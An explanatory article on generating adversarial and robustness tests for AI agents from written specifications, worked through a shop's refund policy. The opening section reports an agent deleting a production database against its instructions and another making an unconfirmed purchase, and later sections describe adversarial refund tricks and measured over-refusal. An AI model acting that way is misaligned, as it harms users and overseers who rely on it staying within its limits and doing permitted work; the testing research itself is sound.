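# Generating adversarial and robustness tests from a written specification of an AI system's behaviour

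## What it means to test an AI system from a written specification

Specification-based testing checks a system against a written statement of how it should behave, called the *specification*. For an AI system, this can be the guidelines a developer publishes for its models, a company policy, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it) or a system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests). A tester takes each requirement in the text, sets up situations where it applies, runs the system in them and compares its behaviour with the text. The specification is separate from any single test or version of the system, so a shop that replaces the model behind its help desk can check the new model against the same refund policy.

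The *system under test* may be a chat model, an application built around one, or an *agent*, which is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. An agent's mistakes can be damaging because its actions change things outside the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's web agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both agents as capable. Each broke a requirement that fits in one short sentence, which makes the requirement natural to test.

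### A refund rule and three cases

Suppose an online shop's policy lets a support agent refund purchases of up to 100 dollars within 30 days. The agent must ask the customer to confirm before it pays, and must pass larger claims to a person.

A tester breaks this into *rules*, single requirements narrow enough to check on their own. One rule might be that, for a purchase of at most 100 dollars, the agent gives a refund on request if the purchase is no more than 30 days old, and otherwise does not. The policy uses the word "may", which on a strict reading permits refunds but never requires them, so an agent could refuse every customer without violating it. In writing the rule as a requirement, the tester assumes that the shop wants eligible customers to get their money.

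A *test case* is an input or scenario together with a way to decide whether the system's behaviour is acceptable. Testers start with an unaltered test case, called a *seed case*, and derive variants from it by *perturbation*, a controlled change to the input or to the agent's surroundings.

| Case | Situation | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seed case | A kettle for 60 dollars, day 29. The customer writes: "My kettle leaks and I would like my money back, please." | Ask for confirmation, then refund 60 dollars |
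| Rewording | Same kettle, same day. The customer writes: "kettle drips everywhere, want a refund" | The same decision |
| Changed date | Same kettle, same message as in the seed case, day 31 | No refund |

The two variants catch different faults. An agent that pays everybody passes the seed case and the rewording but fails the day-31 variant. One that pays polite customers and stalls curt ones fails only the rewording.

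The duty to confirm needs a different check, because a closing message such as "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether or not the agent asked first. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) recommend that testers examine the agent's trajectory (the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results), because many failures appear only there.

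### Why a fixed set of examples falls short

The shop could instead write fifty sample conversations, note the right outcome of each and rerun them before every release. This would be worth doing, but the results would apply only to those fifty wordings, and customers will use others.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests whether AI systems still answer benchmark questions correctly when the questions are reworded. A language model rewords questions from standard benchmarks, and the study keeps the rewordings that other models judge equivalent in meaning. Every system then answers at least five versions of each question. A question is reliable for a system if the system answers every version correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. An ordinary benchmark has one wording per question, so a brittle question counts as a success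 or a failure depending on which wording the benchmark's makers happened to choose.

Accuracy can drop sizeably when a model has to succeed consistently, even on easy material. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, grouped them in families of four around a seed prompt, and ran 18 models on them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed across repeated tries and close variants. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so that figure does not carry over to a refund desk that handles only text, though there would probably still be some gap between single-try and consistent accuracy.

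Tests need repeating because a language model can answer the same message differently on different occasions. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that differences in hardware and implementation can change the output even when the model is set to always pick its most probable next word. One correct refund on day 29 therefore does not show that the agent would handle the identical request correctly an hour later. Rabanser and colleagues point out that mean accuracy over many tasks cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same known tasks from one that fails at random equally often, though a shop could plan around the predictable agent much more easily.

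Fixed examples also go out of date when the specification changes. If the shop raises its limit to 150 dollars, someone has to find every stored conversation whose right outcome has changed. A tester who recorded which rule each test case came from can see at once which ones to rebuild.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an *oracle*, something that decides whether the system passed. The oracle may be a program, a person, or a language model (called a *judge* in this role). This decision is often hard, and software engineers call the difficulty the *oracle problem*.

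Part of the refund example is easy to check, because a short program can read the payment log and see whether 60 dollars went out. The agent's written reply is harder. On day 31 a good reply might apologise, cite the policy, or suggest a repair, in any order and in countless wordings, while a bad one might decline the refund and then promise that a colleague will make an exception. Comparing replies with a stored model answer would reject most of the good ones. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) identifies this as a difference from traditional software, whose outputs typically come from a predefined, finite set, whereas language models write open-ended text and one input has several valid answers. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds sensitivity to context and non-determinism, and notes that with all of these together even human labellers may disagree on what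 counts as correct. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that an assertion has to allow a range of acceptable behaviour and still catch the real failures.

A written specification gives a test verdict a stated basis. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software, and examines what each verdict is based on. In just over half of those studies, the verdict was not based on a specification. A judge that has the 30-day rule in front of it and a judge that only rates whether a reply seems appropriate may both return "fail", but only the first judge's verdict can be defended by pointing to a sentence the shop wrote. That sentence may still be vague, or the judge may misread it.

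### Three older ideas

Software engineers met the oracle problem long before language models existed, and current methods for AI systems borrow heavily from their answers.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers studied the test cases that exposed an error and discarded the ones that passed. They proposed building new cases from the passed ones. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester can run the program both ways, and if the two distances differ, the program has an error. The tester doesn't need to know the true distance.

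Such a statement of how outputs should relate when inputs change in a known way is a *metamorphic relation*. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, it has the form

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the system, x₁ the original input, x₂ the changed one, R_i the relation between the inputs and R_o the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For the kettle, R_i could be "x₂ is a rewording of x₁" and R_o "both lead to the same decision". One relation of this kind serves for any number of seed cases, and none of them needs a labelled answer.

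Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier work on language processing, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 18 percent of the tests violated their relation. The researchers inspected a sample of over 900 violations by hand and found that about 62 percent were real faults. They also compared the models' answers with labelled answers. In roughly 27 percent of all tests, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong, typically because the model gave a similarly wrong answer to the changed input. In the same way, an agent that refuses every refund would pass a test that only checks whether rewording changes its decision. This is a good reason to pair the reworded kettle message with cases whose right outcome the specification fixes, and to rely on relations alone where the specification gives no single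 answer, as with a rule that the agent should be courteous to all customers.

Property-based testing, the second of these ideas, replaces individual examples with a general law and lets a program look for exceptions. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, described a tool for the programming language Haskell in which the programmer writes the law as a short function, such as one stating that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The tool tries the law on 100 random inputs and prints a counterexample if it finds one. Claessen and Hughes treated these laws as a specification that a machine can check. When they tested a program they knew well, a routine for matching logical terms, the tool found no errors in the program but did find errors in the specification. One law that had looked obvious was false in certain circular cases, and they had to correct it.

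They also warned of a false sense of security. The same routine had passed every test, but over 95 percent of the relevant cases were trivial. The same thing can happen with the refund rule. Suppose a tester draws purchase ages evenly from 0 to 365 days and prices evenly from 0 to 1,000 dollars. Fewer than one case in a hundred will qualify for a refund, so an agent that refuses everybody will score above 99 percent. The tester has to concentrate the cases around day 30 and 100 dollars, where the decision changes.

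CheckList brought both ideas to language models of an earlier generation. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked testers to go through a list of linguistic abilities, such as handling negation or names, and to write up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the kettle on day 29.
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, like the wording of the request.
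- A directional expectation test changes something that should move the answer in a known direction, like the date.

The CheckList paper applied its method to commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. Changing a place name in a tweet about an airline changed the Google service's classification in 20.8 percent of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 90 to 100 percent of the time. These results date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how present models perform. The paper's finding about the method itself is less dated. Microsoft's own team, whose product had already been through extensive testing and many rounds of customer complaints, used the method to find numerous unknown bugs in about five hours. CheckList's tests came from a general list of abilities and the tester's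 imagination, rather than from a company's written specification.

### Robustness tests, adversarial tests and proofs

A *robustness test* checks whether behaviour stays acceptable under a perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues restrict their robustness measures to natural variation and incidental faults, such as a customer who writes "end my plan" where another writes "cancel my subscription", a database that returns its fields in a new order, or a tool that times out. For rewordings, they divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. An agent that handles 90 of 100 original tasks and 81 of 100 rewordings scores 0.9. The ratio should be reported with the plain accuracy, because an agent that handles only 40 of 100 in each set scores 1.

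An *adversarial test* uses an input that someone designed or searched for in order to make the system fail. On day 31 the customer might claim that the shop's manager has already approved the refund, or the buyer of a 180-dollar coffee machine might ask for two refunds of 90. Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* says that ordinary evaluation sets should resemble the inputs the product will receive in use, while adversarial sets should contain inputs likely to cause a failure. Even a harmless-sounding question on a sensitive subject can be an adversarial input.

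The same message could appear in either kind of test, and how to read the result depends on how the tester picked it. If 5 percent of a fair sample of ordinary rewordings lead to a wrong refund, the shop can expect about that rate from customers who write in similar ways. When the tester instead uses a collection of tricks and 5 percent succeed, the shop learns that those tricks work, but almost nothing about how often it will lose money.

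Neither kind of test amounts to a proof. Claessen and Hughes illustrate the difference with a half adder, a small circuit that adds two bits. A theorem prover can establish that swapping the inputs never changes the output, whereas QuickCheck reports only that 100 tests passed. They tested first to remove obvious bugs and ran the prover afterwards, because proofs for larger circuits took a long time. A programmer might likewise prove that the shop's payment tool never sends more than 100 dollars, if the limit is in its code. A proof about the agent's decisions would have to cover every message a customer could write, while tests cover only the messages somebody tried. Ribeiro and colleagues were similarly cautious when the commercial services passed their simple fairness checks, describing the models as "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

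### From text to conclusions

Current tools can automate all six steps from a written specification to a list of failures. A mistake at any step carries through to the end. For example, a tester who misreads "within 30 days" will get wrong verdicts even if the tools work perfectly.

1. **Text.** The tester settles which document, in which version, counts as the specification.
2. **Rules.** The tester, or a language model, splits the text into separate requirements and marks those that a test can check.
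3. **Cases.** Each rule gets seed cases. *Rule coverage* is the share of testable rules that at least one suitable test case exercises; a suite that never tries a claim above 100 dollars leaves the duty to involve a person uncovered.
4. **Perturbations.** The tester alters the seed cases, and a *validity gate* checks that each variant still tests what it should. A rewording that complains about the kettle but no longer asks for money back has to go.
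5. **Verdicts.** An oracle passes or fails each run. Some reported failures will be *false alarms*, which on inspection do not break the specification, as when a crude program flags a correct refusal because the word "refund" occurs in it.
6. **Conclusions.** The tester works out what the failures imply, and how much the suite could have missed. One measure of the latter is the *mutation score*, the share of deliberately planted faults that the suite detects: change the agent's instructions from 30 days to 300, run everything again, and see whether any test fails.

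## Turning the document into separate, checkable rules

Most AI systems fall under more than one text that a tester can take rules from. Developers' published guidelines, such as the Model Spec from OpenAI and Claude's Constitution from Anthropic, are often called model specs. A business that builds an agent on a developer's model adds a system prompt and descriptions of the agent's tools. It usually also has existing policies, such as the refund terms its human staff follow.

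### Guidelines, system prompts and policies

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but leaves open how to train a model to produce it. OpenAI writes it mainly for people to read, and it covers only the model, not product features such as memory and monitoring. The text also describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do, so a failed test may reflect a goal that training has not reached yet.

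The Model Spec contains several kinds of guidance, some easier to turn into tests than others. No user or developer can lift a hard rule, so a test case for one can have a fixed outcome. Defaults hold only until someone asks for something else, so a tester needs one case where nobody has asked and another where the user has. Decision rubrics list considerations for grey areas. For example, the model should prefer actions with reversible side effects but balance this against finishing the task quickly. A tester can turn a rubric into a list of points for a judge to consider, but not into a single right answer.

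Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that system prompts usually contain operational details such as the available tools, whereas a model may have no access to its developer's guidelines while it answers. A chat model that breaks the Model Spec may therefore have learned the rule badly in training, while an agent that breaks its system prompt has disregarded text it was given.

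Tool descriptions add facts about what an agent can do, but often omit what it is allowed to do. Willmott (2026), in *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With a Brain the Size of a Planet*, gives the example of a meeting-booking skill whose description states that the agent can book meetings but doesn't specify for whom.

Chan thinks specifications from the businesses that deploy models could be more useful than the developers' own, because a developer with many kinds of users is unlikely to settle questions specific to one trade, such as whether to refund a leaking kettle returned on day 31. System cards are a weaker source, since prompting can test only some of their claims. Chan also finds it hard to tell which intended behaviours the cards evaluate. For example, the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex discusses data-destructive actions but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to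 ask for approval when it should.

### Keeping the specification apart from the system

A specification is reusable if a team stores it outside the system, versions it, and can rerun its tests after changing the model or the prompt. Willmott, who works at the testing company Safe Intelligence, argues that when teams switch agent platforms, they risk losing their accumulated definition of correct behaviour if it is stored in the old one. He suggests a version-controlled repository that holds the rules, the business's vocabulary, its user permissions and the amount of disturbance the agent must tolerate. The vocabulary matters because a general language model may treat "gross profit" and "gross sales" as closely related, but a rewording that swaps them changes the question.

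Safe Intelligence released a product along these lines, Spec27, in 2026. According to the company's own description, *Specification-Driven Repeatability*, a team saves a specification once, attaches each new version of an agent to it and compares the results across runs. The company uses "specification" more broadly than usual, since a Spec27 specification can also contain the dataset, the judges and the attack methods.

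A score also depends on the version of the specification it was measured against. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, scored OpenAI's models against the Model Spec and found 72 percent compliance for GPT-4o, 80 percent for o3 and 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. They attribute most of this increase to real improvement, but expected some increase anyway because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Similarly, once the shop raises its limit to 150 dollars, an unchanged agent that passes a 120-dollar claim to a person starts to fail. Recording the policy's version with every result helps avoid mistaking a change in the policy for a change in the agent.

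### What counts as a rule

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rules in the Model Spec release of August 18, 2026. It counts a statement as a rule if the statement prescribes the assistant's behaviour in some situation and is specific enough for someone to judge compliance. "The assistant may refuse" is a rule because it grants a permission, but "the assistant may encounter errors" is not. The paper leaves out example conversations, definitions, reasons and repetitions. It normally treats a sentence as one rule, even if the sentence lists several actions, and splits only sentences that state separable policies.

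OpenAI had already marked 279 passages with short codes. Xie and colleagues found many requirements without one and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to mark 126 more, which brought the total to 405. A tester who relied on OpenAI's own markers would have missed nearly a third of the rules. The paper writes each rule as

(t, A, P, Q)

where t is the code that leads back to the source passage, A the authority level (which settles conflicts between rules of different rank), P the precondition under which the rule applies, and Q what must then hold. For the refund agent, P could be "the customer claims more than 100 dollars" and Q "the agent passes the claim to a person".

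Xie and colleagues also attached to each rule the relevant examples, definitions and exceptions from elsewhere in the document. A rule can mislead without them. On its own, "refund purchases within 30 days" seems to cover a 900-dollar television, but another sentence in the policy requires that claim to go to a person.

### ASSERT, from description to scores

Several tools now automate this work along with the steps that follow it. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* introduces an open-source framework, released in 2026, that starts from a plain description of the wanted behaviour and ends with scored results:

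1. **Systematization.** A language model expands a broad description, such as "unsafe health guidance", into definitions, patterns and edge cases, drawing on earlier work about the concept.
2. **Taxonomy.** ASSERT converts the result into a draft list of permissible and impermissible behaviours. Developers and policy experts can edit the list before anything else runs.
3. **Test cases.** The developer names the dimensions that matter, such as the type of request, the kind of user or the tools available. ASSERT then generates a stratified set, meaning that the cases are spread across those conditions. They may be single messages or whole conversations, harmless or adversarial.
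4. **Runs.** The framework runs the cases on the system under test and records tool calls, retrieved documents and intermediate actions along with the reply.
5. **Scores.** A judge labels each recorded run, gives its reasons, and cites both the action that decided the verdict and the behaviour or policy decision that supports it.

For the refund agent, a developer might declare the purchase's age, its price and the customer's tone as dimensions. A person can check the editable list in the second stage for misreadings, for instance if the draft treats day 30 as too late. This check is worth the effort because the judge's citation may point only to the taxonomy. If the taxonomy misstates the policy, the verdict will still look well supported.

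Microsoft tested ASSERT internally on five behaviours and three target models, comparing it with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same description. ASSERT covered roughly 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also produced about half as many cases where all three models behaved the same way. These results are given only as ratios, so 1.2 times the coverage could mean 60 percent instead of 50, or 96 instead of 80. In a second study, on more than ten behaviours, judges typically agreed with human annotators in 80 to 90 percent of cases, while the annotators agreed with one another in about 90 percent.

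ASSERT's developers warn that vague specifications still produce vague scenarios, that synthetic conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that judges can be unreliable where a policy draws subtle distinctions. They advise against treating the results as a compliance certificate, and they often find the individual failures more useful than the total score. In their demonstration with a travel-planning agent, the same five scenarios gave 40 percent over-refusal and 60 percent policy violation. A single score would have hidden that the agent erred in both directions.

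### Missed rules and invented rules

ASSERT fills in much that the description leaves out, which helps when the description is one line long. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) take a stricter approach in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, extends PromptPex, an earlier tool for single prompts, to check recorded agent trajectories. They instruct the model that extracts the rules to take only those the source text directly states, and to return an empty list if it finds none of a given type. The types include rules about what the agent writes, rules about the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and limits on the values it passes to a tool. One airline agent's instructions yielded 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its steps.

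Sharma and colleagues checked the extraction by hand on a small sample from a telecom agent. Nine of ten extracted rules were fully grounded in the prompt, and the tenth omitted a condition. The rules covered nine of ten passages from the prompt, and the missing one concerned formatting. These results are encouraging, but the sample is too small to pin down the error rate. One error in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent.

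The extracted rules exposed behaviour that final outcomes don't show. Sharma and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that scores an agent mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a perfect score in 58 runs, but AgentPex found a procedural violation in 48 of them. Many of these violations were minor, however. Across all the model's runs, 449 of the 723 recorded violations were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

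Even AgentPex does some guessing, since it predicts a plan for each task. One agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights, but AgentPex marked it down for not fetching the bookings again afterwards, a step that came from the predicted plan. Microsoft's project page for the tool, unlike the paper, describes extracting both explicit and implicit rules.

Extracting only the rules a policy states misses those its writers thought too obvious to write down. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also lets a model infer unwritten rules, such as that only a reservation's owner may have it changed.

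Rules with a clear basis in the text can also come out wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written policies into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. Their program repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 percent for a retailer, because those rules could not work as extracted. The model had turned "Authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up and authenticate the user. It had also attached a confirmation requirement to eight tools that only read data, so an agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules relied on inputs that the tool does not accept. In a test suite, rules like these would fail agents that behave correctly.

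The instructions to the extracting model can cause both kinds of error. *EDGEGEN* (2026), a method for generating unusual cases for agents, prompts the model for an exact number of rules. The model has to pad the list if the policy contains fewer rules than that, and leave some out if it contains more.

In testing, inventing a rule is usually less dangerous than missing one. An invented rule leads to false alarms, but if every rule cites its source, anyone who looks into one will find that no sentence in the policy supports it. A missed rule produces no signal. Rule coverage doesn't reveal it either, because coverage counts only the rules on the list, so a suite can reach 100 percent without ever testing the duty to confirm a refund. A reasonable compromise is to extract only the rules the policy states, put inferred rules on a separate list for the policy's owner to accept or reject, and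 go back over every passage that no rule cites, as Quan and colleagues do. The list should also be checked for duplicates because, as Sharma and colleagues note, one instruction can end up under two headings, and a single mistake then counts twice.

### Testing models against their developers' guidelines

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole process to published guidelines. It uses language models in three roles: a test maker writes prompts, a candidate answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer complies.

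The test maker takes one statement at a time and proposes situations in which it applies. For "be rationally optimistic", one situation is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The test maker writes prompts for the situation, the candidate answers, and the judge rates the answers from 1 to 5. These ratings guide the choice of further situations. Ahmed and colleagues then selected 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly over the ratings so that the set would bring out both good and bad answers. They checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4.1 played all three roles at this stage. The 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google produced 2,360 prompts in total.

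They then tested 16 models from six developers. Their main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of a model's answers that the same model judges to comply with its developer's guidelines. In these 2025 results, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over judges from all three companies changed the scores little, so a judge's leniency towards its own answers probably does not explain the gaps.

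These scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each company's models were tested against a different text. Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan considers it unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. Because of how Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts, 0.816 is also not a compliance rate for ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

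Their close reading of two OpenAI statements has held up better. Under the first, a refusal should be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. Compliance was easy to judge, and most models outside the GPT family did badly because their refusals were long and could sound judgemental. The second, on imminent harm, begins by telling the assistant to try proactively to prevent harm in the real world, but then requires it to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice, "without detailing what the advice should be used for". In one test case, several models explained how to perform CPR. This would have helped prevent the harm, but the judge models marked the answers as violations.

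Ahmed and colleagues criticise the judges for applying the statement literally rather than following its intent, and they criticise the statement for its wording. The wording seems the more important problem, because the answers did break the sentence as OpenAI had written it. The verdicts are therefore not strictly false alarms, and a more careful judge might well have reached them too. A tool that splits the statement into two rules, one to prevent harm and one to keep advice generic, would pass the same answer on the first and fail it on the second. To fix this, OpenAI needs to state which rule takes precedence.

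Guo and Wolfe address such problems by giving the judge a short rubric with each prompt, explaining what compliance means in that case. Their 596 prompts cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has set up a bot that must only reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The rubric accepts only a single haiku. People reviewed every rubric and compared its verdicts with human labels on sample answers. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the judge, but that in practice the rubrics made the verdicts more accurate. However, each rubric covers only its own case. If one accepts CPR instructions, that decision is recorded in the test suite, where readers of the guidelines won't see it.

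### Disagreement as a sign of unclear rules

Companies can look for unclear passages before a judge has trouble applying them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this by searching for requests on which models disagree. They reason that when guidelines leave a question open, models trained on them receive mixed signals and answer it differently.

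Starting from a list of 3,307 values, they drew random pairs and had models write requests that force a choice between the two. After filtering they had over 410,000. One user wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, without any caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and a judge scored each answer for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against it) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement of a group of models M on a request x is

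D(x, M) = max { SD(scores for value 1), SD(scores for value 2) }

where SD is the standard deviation over the models in M.

Three judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues were most interested in requests on which all five failed, reasoning that if a wide variety of answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. All five failed on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 percent of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Much of this difference reflects a higher overall failure rate, since at least one model failed on 23.9 percent of the random requests and on 82.1 percent of the high-disagreement ones. Among requests with any failure, the share on which all five failed rose only from 4.6 to 6.2 percent.

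The individual cases are better evidence. In some, refusing a risky but possibly legitimate request violated a rule to assume best intentions, while helping violated the safety rules. Models gave opposite answers to a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, depending on how they interpreted "objective point of view". When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. All these answers complied with the Model Spec, so it gave no reason to prefer the ones that suggested alternatives.

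The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One answer supplied a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 found no falsehood in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of these disagreements came from different interpretations of the text, and few from oversight. Teams can easily check for such disagreements, and a rule that two judges keep disagreeing about probably needs rewriting.

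### Contradictions in the text itself

Xie and colleagues consider disagreement between models an indirect signal that can mislead in both directions. Models may disagree because of their training, and outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec shaped which model. A contradiction also produces no disagreement if all the models happen to resolve it the same way.

They therefore looked for contradictions in the 405 rules directly. They count two rules of equal authority as contradictory if some feasible situation triggers both and no behaviour can satisfy both, even given the document's examples and exceptions. Their tool, VeriSpec, groups related rules and has a language model search each group. To report a contradiction, the model must describe a concrete situation, show why both rules apply, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves it.

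Without this burden of proof, the same model working on the same groups reported 221 conflicts, of which human reviewers confirmed 3. With it, the model reported 13, of which they confirmed 5. When the model received the entire document in one prompt, it reported 16, and reviewers confirmed none of them. Even the best of these methods was wrong more often than right, so a person has to review each reported conflict.

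One confirmed conflict arises when a developer wants the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" translated for automatic processing. One rule requires the assistant to transform such text without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. A different case, in which a user who has put her child at risk writes "Tell me I'm not a bad mom," seems weaker. Under one rule the assistant "may" offer polite reassurance, and another rule forbids flattery. An assistant that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, so this is hardly a contradiction by the paper's own definition. Xie and colleagues sent all five cases to OpenAI, whose Model Spec developers responded positively and started internal discussions.

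Chan warns that the pressure to show good results in public testing could lead developers to word behaviours vaguely or leave out those their models perform poorly on.

### Rewriting a refund rule

The shop's policy contains the sentence "The agent must ask the customer to confirm before it pays." A tester can't tell from this sentence whether "I would like my money back, please" already counts as confirmation, whether the agent has to name the amount, or whether one "yes" covers both payments if a customer returns a kettle and a toaster.

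Such choices can greatly change a result. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3 percent of an airline agent's data-changing tool calls violated the airline's policy, but 36.8 percent did under a more permissive reading of the policy's confirmation clause.

The prompt in *EDGEGEN* asks for rules of the form "WHEN X situation, agent MUST/MUST NOT do Y", and for behaviour that an observer can see. Applied to the shop's sentence, with a source and a list of assumptions added, this gives:

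| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Source | Refund policy, version 3, sentence on confirmation |
| When | The agent is about to call the refund tool |
| Must | Have sent a message that names the item and the amount and asks the customer to agree, and have received the customer's agreement |
| Must not | Treat the original request as agreement, or use one agreement for two payments |
| Evidence | The order of messages and tool calls in the trajectory |
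| Assumptions | The message has to name the item and the amount; each payment needs its own agreement |

A program can find the refund call in the trajectory, check that a message from the agent and a reply from the customer came before it, and compare the amounts. Deciding whether "fine, whatever" is an agreement takes a judge or a person. The shop needs to approve the last row, because the tester chose the stricter reading each time. If the owner thinks asking twice about a kettle and a toaster will only annoy people, the tester can change one line now instead of sorting through hundreds of generated cases later.

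## Building test cases from the rules

A checkable rule states when it applies and what must then happen, but the tester still needs inputs that test it. A single-prompt test needs only text, while a test of an agent also needs a database with suitable records and a customer who can answer questions, which makes it much more work to build.

### PromptPex and single prompts

Many programs use a language model for one step of a larger task, inserting text into a fixed prompt and reading the answer with ordinary code. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates tests for such prompts. Its main example is a prompt for tagging parts of speech. The model receives a sentence and one word from it, and must return only the tag for that word. It must return "Unknown" if none of the listed tags fits, and "CantAnswer" if it is unable to tag the word.

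PromptPex uses a language model for each of these steps:

1. **Input specification.** The model describes what counts as a valid input, in this case a sentence in natural language and a single word from it. The prompt doesn't rule out compounds such as "ice cream", so "single" is the model's own assumption, which the developer can correct.
2. **Output rules.** The model lists requirements that someone could check by looking at the answer alone. One is that the answer contains only the tag, without other text or formatting.
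3. **Inverse rules.** The model writes the opposite of each output rule, for example that the answer gives the tag together with the name of the part of speech.
4. **Tests.** For every rule and every inverse rule, the model writes valid inputs. It records which rule each input came from and why it chose that input.

Inverse rules help the model generating the tests find inputs that could lead to a violation. One test written from an inverse rule asks for the tag of the word "Play", which can be a noun or a verb. Because of this ambiguity, the model being tested may return both tags, which breaks the original rule. Another generated test, "The researchers documented carefully; carefully", gives it no similar reason to return two tags. The same method works for the refund policy. The inverse of "no refund after 30 days" is "a refund after 30 days", and a tester looking for situations that might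 lead to such a refund could think of a customer whose parcel arrived a week late.

The extracted rules are also useful for improving the prompt. Some models interpreted the seemingly clear instruction "Return only the part of speech tag" as asking for the tag instead of the word "noun", and added an explanation of their choice. GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" before the tag, which would break any code that expects the tag alone.

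The judge in PromptPex receives the prompt and the answer but not the input, so it can check whether an answer has the right form but not whether it is correct. If a model tags "quick" in "quick brown fox" as a noun, the answer passes. Sharma and colleagues describe this as testing compliance rather than correctness, and leave the developer to add the right answers. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) presents a command-line version that can also use a chosen model to write the expected answers. These would still need checking, since that model can tag words wrongly too.

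### Why more failures do not make a better test suite

Sharma and colleagues used PromptPex to generate tests for 22 prompts and ran each test once on each of four models, gpt-oss and three smaller ones. For comparison, they asked GPT-5 to write valid, varied and challenging tests directly from each prompt, without extracting any rules. The PromptPex tests led to more non-compliant answers than GPT-5's on all four models. Tests from inverse rules caused non-compliance more often than tests from the rules themselves, and this difference was largest on gpt-oss, the most capable of the four.

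On average, 89 percent of the extracted rules were grounded in the prompt, according to a judge model. The rest filled gaps in the prompt. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles into categories didn't specify whether the answer could include an explanation, so the extracting model added a rule against one.

To check for missing rules, the researchers rebuilt each prompt from a description of its task and the extracted rules, then compared how often the original and rebuilt prompts failed. The failure rates had a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent, but this measure ignores the overall size of the numbers. A rebuilt prompt that failed exactly twice as often on everything would still score 100 percent. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the rules were complete.

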